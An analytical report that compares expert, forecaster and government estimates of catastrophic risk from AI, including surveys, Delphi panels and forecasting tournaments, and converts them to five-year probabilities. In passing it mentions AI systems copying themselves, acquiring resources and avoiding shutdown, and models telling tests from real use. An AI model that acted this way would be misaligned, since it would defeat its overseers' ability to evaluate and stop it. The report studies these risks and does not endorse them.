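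The foreword describes the scenarios as a shared baseline for planning across government. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in the workshops, including the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the risk register. The health department had already adapted three of the scenarios, including Take-Off, to test its own strategies, and had treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption. British officials can therefore plan for a scenario in which people have lost control of AI, although the scenario has no assigned probability or entry in the register.

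### The international report's wording

The *International AI Safety Report* covers the same subject with a wider range of experts. Its 2026 edition describes loss of control as having an uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, which is close to RAND's "deeply uncertain". But RAND's researchers found no compelling evidence for an AI takeover in the next 30 years, while Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a serious possibility that researchers should monitor. They judged in early 2026 that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. They also reported that AI models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities harder to detect before release.

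The first edition, published in January 2025, divided expert opinion into three groups. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but was severe enough to deserve attention. This disagreement is understandable because the danger requires capability, propensity and access together, so an expert who doubts any one of them will think the scenario improbable.

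### The State Department's commission

One government-commissioned review is far more alarming than the rest. In late 2022 the US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small American company, to study the security risks of advanced AI. The company's report, *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, came out in early 2024, some months before RAND's. Gladstone warned that in the worst case the most advanced systems could pose an "extinction-level threat" to humanity, and compared AI's possible effect on global security to that of the introduction of nuclear weapons.

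The authors interviewed more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and staff at the leading AI companies. They proposed that Congress create a new agency to regulate AI and ban training models with more than a set amount of computing power. RAND's researchers, working for a different department, listed a pause in AI development only as one possible way to reduce the risk. They mainly recommended funding more research and writing plans once the evidence was adequate. The two teams therefore disagreed about whether to act at once on weak evidence of an enormous danger or to study it first.

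Gladstone and RAND disagreed less about likelihood than their language suggests. "Extinction-level" describes how bad the worst case would be, and RAND's researchers also accepted that AI could in principle disempower humanity. Gladstone also asked technical staff at AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Its report warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, which is weak evidence against an estimate of 4% and somewhat stronger evidence against one of 20%.

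The State Department did not adopt these conclusions. The report carries a notice, much like the one in RAND's assessment, that it does not reflect the views of the department or the American government. Commissioning a study shows that some officials thought the question worth asking, but the findings depend heavily on the sources used. Gladstone drew on interviews with people inside the industry, many of whom were already worried, while RAND drew on published research, which contained little evidence either way.

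## Surveys and Delphi studies of AI experts

Surveys avoid some of the problems with Gladstone's interviews and RAND's literature search because researchers ask a large group the same question and count the answers. However, the choice of people to ask, low response rates, and question wording can all skew the results.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in a Delphi study, a survey with repeated rounds and feedback between them. The researchers, mainly at the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech, ran the rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job, for instance at an AI laboratory or governance organisation, or at least three substantial publications on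 AI governance and risk.

The researchers took 24 kinds of risk from an existing catalogue, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. The catastrophic level covered more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as intangible harm on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy.

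Each expert did this for two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. Before the later rounds, the researchers sent out charts of the group's answers, along with experts' anonymous comments explaining them.

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The researchers list these five as the most severe, apart from the last, which they report separately:

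| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems. With mitigations, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The other 19 stayed between 5% and 10%.

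These figures can't simply be added up, because the risks overlap heavily. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every category described the same few events, the combined chance would be little more than the highest single figure, about 21%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

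After three rounds of feedback, the experts still disagreed about catastrophe. Their estimates of typical harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but they differed sharply over the probability of the top level. On AI pursuing its own goals, some thought existing kinds of system could not have goals, while others thought a failure was unlikely but could be sudden and catastrophic. The published figures are averages across these positions, and a minority of very high answers can raise an average substantially.

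### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

A loss of $100 billion is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual economic output, yet on the panel's scale it is as severe as a million deaths. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after trial participants pointed out that some of the harms on the list already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that the intangible examples may not match the others in severity, and that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

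This broad definition helps explain the result for environmental harm. Few experts can have expected the energy use of data centres to kill a million people by 2030, but losses of $100 billion or lasting damage to ecosystems are easier to imagine. Only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any of the 24 risks. The definition also matters for inequality and unemployment, because a modest rise in joblessness across several large economies could cost more than $100 billion.

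The Delphi figures are poor evidence about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the study used a looser threshold. The researchers compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used the stricter one, where estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, about 30 to 1,000 times smaller than 10%. Their results were closer, within a factor of ten, to those of a public forecasting platform that asked whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

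MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for the public, argues that most established risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action. The frameworks cited in the full paper are American dam safety guidelines. Dam engineers can estimate probabilities from inspections, flood records and past failures, whereas the panel had little more than judgement for several of the highest-rated risks. The comparison still helps show how worried the panel was, because its members were describing a level of danger that regulators of other technologies would not accept.

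### AI in the Global Risks Report

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed a much broader group of more than 1,300 experts and leaders from business, government, universities and civil society. They rated the severity of more than 30 risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years, close to the bottom, and 5th over ten years, the largest rise of any risk. Only misinformation and three environmental risks ranked above it on the ten-year list.

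The same people produced both rankings, so a difference between samples cannot explain the rise. The rise suggests that many respondents see AI as a serious danger that is still some years away. If so, a government that plans two to five years ahead could leave AI off its main list without disagreeing with them about the longer term.

However, the ranking does not show how likely respondents thought an AI catastrophe was. They rated severity, so someone who thought a disaster very improbable could still give it a high score. AI could also move up the ranking simply because respondents expected other problems, such as trade disputes, to fade. The category is broad too, and some respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs rather than mass deaths.

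### Surveys of machine-learning authors

The best-known percentage estimates come from surveys of machine-learning researchers that AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 people who had published the year before in six leading conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered two conferences and had 738 respondents, a response rate of about 17%.

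Every respondent answered one general question about long-run outcomes and then one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. The general question asked them to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Each extinction question asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a different cause or time limit.

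| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

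The medians hardly changed between the two rounds. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. Saeri and colleagues report means in the Delphi study, so their 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and the machine-learning authors' median of 5% are different kinds of average for different events.

In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

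The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is closer to a question about existential risk than one about extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method that she does not know how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence it is a small part. A headline that gives 5% as the risk that AI kills everyone is therefore inaccurate. The figure also covers all future time, except in the version of the question with a 100-year limit.

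AI Impacts had not published the results of its 2024 round by October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human opinion. It put the first of the extinction questions to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in its title is not independent support for the human figures, because language models learn from human writing, which includes much debate about this risk. The machine-learning authors answered in October 2023, before almost all of the growth in AI systems' ability to complete long software tasks that the British government cites in its 2026 scenarios.

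The headline result of a more recent survey is about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress over five years would make them most optimistic, and about 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution, but the two surveys asked different questions of different samples. Researchers could also want a slower pace for reasons other than catastrophe.

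### Who was invited and who answered

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey did not respond. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part, which would inflate the estimates of risk. Grace replies that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also offered each participant $50, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

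Her best evidence that committed campaigners cannot account for the headline figure comes from within the sample. Only about 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

The comparison does not measure the views of people who ignored the email, and those views would not have to be very different to change the median. On the general question, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%, though perhaps not far below. Whatever the non-respondents believe, more than 1,500 published AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad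 as extinction.

AI Impacts found that some groups were less likely to reply, which would bias the risk estimates in opposite directions. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 answered, and 2 of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research, such as drawing attention away from more immediate problems.

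Selection is a bigger problem for the Delphi study because it starts with how the study defined an expert. Almost all of the panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who consider a risk negligible seldom choose to work on it. The researchers could calculate a response rate only for people they invited directly or whom other participants nominated. Of those 826 people, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other experts volunteered through a public form or heard of the study through professional contacts.

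Saeri and colleagues accept that their panellists may be more concerned than AI experts in general, and that rating only their own specialism may have raised their estimates further. They argue that non-specialists could not tell 24 technical risks apart. Both points are good reasons to trust the panel's ranking of the risks more than its percentages, although the differences between the top few are too small to support a firm order.

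Critics can make the opposite complaint about the machine-learning authors, that their estimates may be low because they have not studied how things could go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety research. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about the subject tended to give higher estimates. The arguments may persuade those who study them, or worried people may be more likely to study them, and the survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

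How people enter a sample can greatly affect the results. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's average answer to almost the same extinction question was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the machine-learning authors. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the event's organisers attribute the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend. They also changed the wording slightly, had people choose from a set of ranges instead of filling in a blank, and asked the question more than two years later.

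Selection can also favour optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These researchers may expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to be dangerous.

### Wording and forecasting skill

In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 10% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by losing control of advanced AI, but only 5% for the same outcomes caused by AI in any way. These estimates are inconsistent, because the broader question includes loss of control and so cannot have a lower probability. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one of the two questions. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the difference in wording is the most likely cause. A specific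 scenario may be easier to imagine than an unspecified danger.

The median estimate was 5% both with no deadline and with a deadline of 100 years. Respondents may have believed that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the dates. In the second case, a long-run survey figure is a weak basis for estimating the chance over a shorter period, such as the five years of the British register.

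Wording had a larger effect on the same survey's forecasts of AI timelines. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116, almost 70 years later.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking differently changed college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The much lower estimates came from people who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

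AI Impacts doubts that this effect explains its own results. Someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is even harder to explain as a rough way of writing a tiny number. The reply is convincing about what respondents meant, but less so about whether they would have kept their answers after thinking about lightning strikes, because nobody has tried the experiment on the machine-learning authors. Grace points out that people who have thought about the subject for a long time give similar or higher numbers, although they must have come across rare events in that time.

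Even a sincere and settled opinion may be wrong. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on governments, companies, wars and societies' ability to recover, which most of these researchers have never studied. Grace and colleagues say that their participants have no known skill at forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly. The answers also differ so widely that most of them must be far from correct.

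A group's average can be accurate even when its members are not, provided that their errors differ and cancel out. This works well when people guess an animal's weight, because some guess too high and others too low. It works less well if most of the group have read the same arguments or share a professional outlook, since their errors are then in the same direction. Collecting more answers from the same community does not remove this error. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists usually give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that their panel's estimates may therefore be less well calibrated.

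According to Grace, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys have shown that this is false. She also argues that governments have to guess, because any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone relies on a view of the danger, and that many informed guesses are often better than one unstated guess. She does not think the forecasts are very reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for urgent, more careful analysis.

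## Forecasting tournaments and panels

Most survey respondents spend only a few minutes on the question of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute has paid people to spend weeks or months on such questions, write down their reasons and argue with those who disagree. It has also recruited superforecasters, who, unlike the machine-learning authors, have a record of accurate forecasting, though on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

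### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The organisers wrote 59 questions, some about the next few years and others about disasters as late as 2100.

The participants first made their forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read another team's summary of its arguments before settling on final numbers. The organisers also offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These months of argument should have brought out anything the experts knew that the superforecasters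 did not.

Organisers can pay for accurate forecasts about 2024 once that year has passed, but they cannot wait until 2100 to do the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described this problem a few months earlier, explaining that feedback arrives slowly and few short-run events can stand in for the long-run outcome. For the distant questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave an estimate and also predicted the median estimates of the other superforecasters and experts. Participants could earn more the closer these predictions were to the actual medians.

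Reciprocal scoring is based on the idea that careful people tend to follow the evidence, so the best way to predict their conclusions is to study the evidence carefully too. This idea has some support, since people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to forecast short-run events more accurately. But the method rewards participants for knowing what others believe, so if both groups share a mistake, a participant who anticipates it scores better by predicting the mistaken answer.

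The final medians for AI were as follows. The catastrophe figures for 2100 come from 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
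| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times as high for 2100. For catastrophe, the ratio fell from 35 to about 6. Both groups thought a catastrophe was several times more likely than extinction. Forecasters who doubted that AI would kill everyone argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of reaching them.

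Estimates varied enormously within each group. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 0.38% that commentators often quote as the superforecasters' view is their median, and few of them would have agreed on that figure.

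*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that four months of debate hardly moved either side. The institute's earlier *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this skill, as measured by reciprocal scoring, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. This supports the lower estimates only if skill at predicting other people's views carries over to predicting events as far off as 2100. The institute's later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

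The expert sample had a selection problem like the Delphi panel's. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figures are dated, because participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median for AI-caused extinction more than quadrupled. Some of their optimism therefore came from doubt that powerful AI was near, and that doubt was easier to hold in 2022.

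The superforecasters gave AI high priority despite their low estimates of the risk. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share each time. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and then only in the survey after the tournament. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, so they probably saw AI as the more neglected risk.

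### Sceptics and concerned experts

One explanation for the stalemate was that the participants had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had not previously encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb it while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

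The project had 22 participants and one central question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

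The organisers defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that would keep the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count. Some concerned participants may therefore have been more worried about AI than their answers suggest.

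The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Debate does not explain all of this narrowing. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which the researchers regard as moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they had not understood each other.

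They then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that will have an answer by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR (an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete) or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would move them. If no such system appeared, the concerned participants would be reassured that AI had progressed for years without this danger.

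Even so, answering the question would do little to settle the dispute. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 points apart, and the researchers calculated that this gap would shrink on average to 21.5 points, or by about 5%, once the pair knew the answer.

For at least half of each group, the researchers found a question at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. They illustrate this level with two imaginary people. A concerned person starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe and sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring event. The estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it does not. A sceptic starts at 1% and sees a one-in-five chance of some alarming event. The estimate rises to 3.4% if the event happens and falls to 0.4% if it does not. In both cases the possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, average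 out to the starting figure, because anyone who could predict which way the evidence would move their estimate on average should already have changed it.

The two groups also differed in what evidence would change their minds. The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about the development of lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Questions about near-term economic effects and many AI capability milestones, which take up much of the public argument, were not very informative for either group. A more informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising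 news, though they accept that some people may simply follow their peers.

Both groups expected that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it fairly evenly over the millennium.

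These dates rest on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very capable AI. The concerned group started from the fact that many other species died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A forecasting question for 2030 cannot easily test either starting point.

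People can disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe and still agree that governments should act. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

### The 2026 panel

The tournament recorded opinion at one moment. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says he wanted a record of how beliefs about existential risk change, like the one economics has from surveying professional forecasters about inflation since the 1960s. The institute's newer project collects such forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry,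 universities and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Most questions are about ordinary matters, such as how much of America's electricity AI will use by 2030.

The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks. For AI catastrophe, the institute described two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute also asked the experts for estimates without either assumption, and it reports these in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The expert medians are:

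| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Any cause, no assumption about progress | not reported | 4.2% | 10% |

The estimates that assume no particular rate of progress best summarize what the panel expects. The 10% figure assumes rapid progress, and quoting it without that condition doubles the experts' estimate for 2100. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and medians combined like averages, the panel's estimates would imply a chance of rapid progress of about a quarter based on the 2030 and 2050 figures, and about three-eighths based on the 2100 figures. These implied chances are rough because neither condition holds exactly. For example, progress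 could fall between slow and rapid.

The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally gave 23% as the experts' probability for the rapid scenario, but the institute corrected the description after readers objected. The panellists had been predicting how their fellow panellists would answer in 2030, not how likely the scenario was. A forecaster who was 90% sure of slower progress could still expect a sizeable minority of colleagues to disagree.

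The experts' timelines help to explain why the slow scenario gets so much weight. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the previous survey, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a demanding definition based on non-physical work. The experts' median date for its arrival, if it does arrive, was 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047. Readers who expect such systems within a few years have reason to lean towards the rapid-progress estimates, even if they otherwise trust the panel.

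The AI experts in the 2022 tournament estimated a 12% chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100, higher than this panel's estimate even under rapid progress. The more likely reason is that the institute asked different people, since it would be surprising if experts had become so much less worried while AI was advancing quickly. The newer panel is about ten times the size of the tournament's AI group and draws on industry, academia and policy, so the earlier sample's links to effective altruism probably account for some of the difference. The institute's summary of the 2026 survey gives catastrophe medians for experts only, so it does not show whether superforecasters have moved from their earlier 2.13%.

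The panel also estimated how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. The institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each person, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers without AI remained substantial. The disagreement is partly about how to count, because a forecaster can attribute a pandemic engineered with AI's help to AI, to biology or to both.

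In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected governments to take warning from smaller disasters and impose protections before harm reached that scale.

The panel thinks such warnings are likely. Its experts and superforecasters both thought the smaller harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) more likely than not by 2050, while the public gave it a 35% chance. If it happens, both experts and superforecasters saw an even chance of it by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance of the event itself gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyber attacks. Military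 systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The two leading causes resemble events that the British register already scores.

The panel also considered dangers other than deaths. The median expert estimated about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts from AI models alongside those of its human panel. It uses the median forecast of four leading models. On 10 September, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These figures are higher than the experts' estimates, and the 2050 figure is three times as high. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

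These forecasts deserve more attention than a survey of what language models say about risk, because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. But like the superforecasters, the models have shown their skill on questions that resolve quickly, and they have learned from many of the same human arguments about AI. Researchers can still ask them the same question every week to track how estimates respond to events.

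### How the form of a question changes the answer

Public estimates of extinction risk can look reasonable and still mean little. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 5% figure falls between the tournament estimates for extinction from any cause, which were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

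The institute then ran the experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, in which people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten examples of rare events. One of the rarest was a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction.

Neither set of answers looks like a settled belief. Percentages may discourage answers below 1%, while the list of rare events implies that very small numbers are normal answers. A median of 1 in 15 million would also make the end of humanity from all causes combined, including nuclear war and plague, less likely than a particular baby becoming president. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the experiment cannot show which had the larger effect. Public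 estimates vary even when everyone answers in percentages. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%.

There is reason to expect steadier answers from experts, since many had a view before anyone asked them, and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. The percentage format also did not prevent either group from giving very low answers. The superforecasters' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and the AI experts' was one in 5,000.

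However, even an effect far smaller than the one on the public would matter. If a list of rare events lowered the AI experts' estimate by a factor of 100, from 3% to 0.03%, it would be well below what superforecasters said in the tournament. The tournament's background material on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Some participants may have been reluctant to stray far from these, and experts who knew the literature would have seen the same numbers elsewhere. Giving experts and superforecasters both versions of the question, with and without the list of examples, would test how much the list affects their estimates.

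Comparisons within one study are more reliable than the absolute figures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about its slow and rapid scenarios in the same format, so a distortion that affected both equally would not change the fivefold difference between them. This reasoning also supports the gap between superforecasters and experts, but less strongly, because one group may be more easily swayed than the other.

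## Official and forecast figures on one scale

Forecasters usually give the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while British officials give the chance of a scenario within five years. A 10% chance spread over the rest of the century amounts to a much smaller one in any five-year period, so the two sets of figures can look further apart than they are. Converting the forecasts to five-year chances shows where an AI catastrophe would fall on the register if officials adopted the forecasters' numbers.

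### From a century to five years

The conversion works through the chance that nothing happens. If P is the chance of a catastrophe over T years, the chance of getting through all T years without one is 1 − P. Those years contain T/5 periods of five years. If the danger is the same in every period, the chance p of a catastrophe in any one of them is:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(5/T)

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in mid-2026, 74.5 years before the end of 2100. The median expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by then if AI progress is rapid, which leaves a 0.9 chance of avoiding one. Raising 0.9 to the power 5/74.5 gives 0.993, so the equivalent chance of a catastrophe over five years is about 0.7%. That falls in band 2 of the British scale, which runs from 0.2% to 1%. The experts' 2% estimate for slow progress becomes about 0.14%, in band 1, and their 5% estimate, which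 assumes no particular pace, becomes 0.34%, in band 2.

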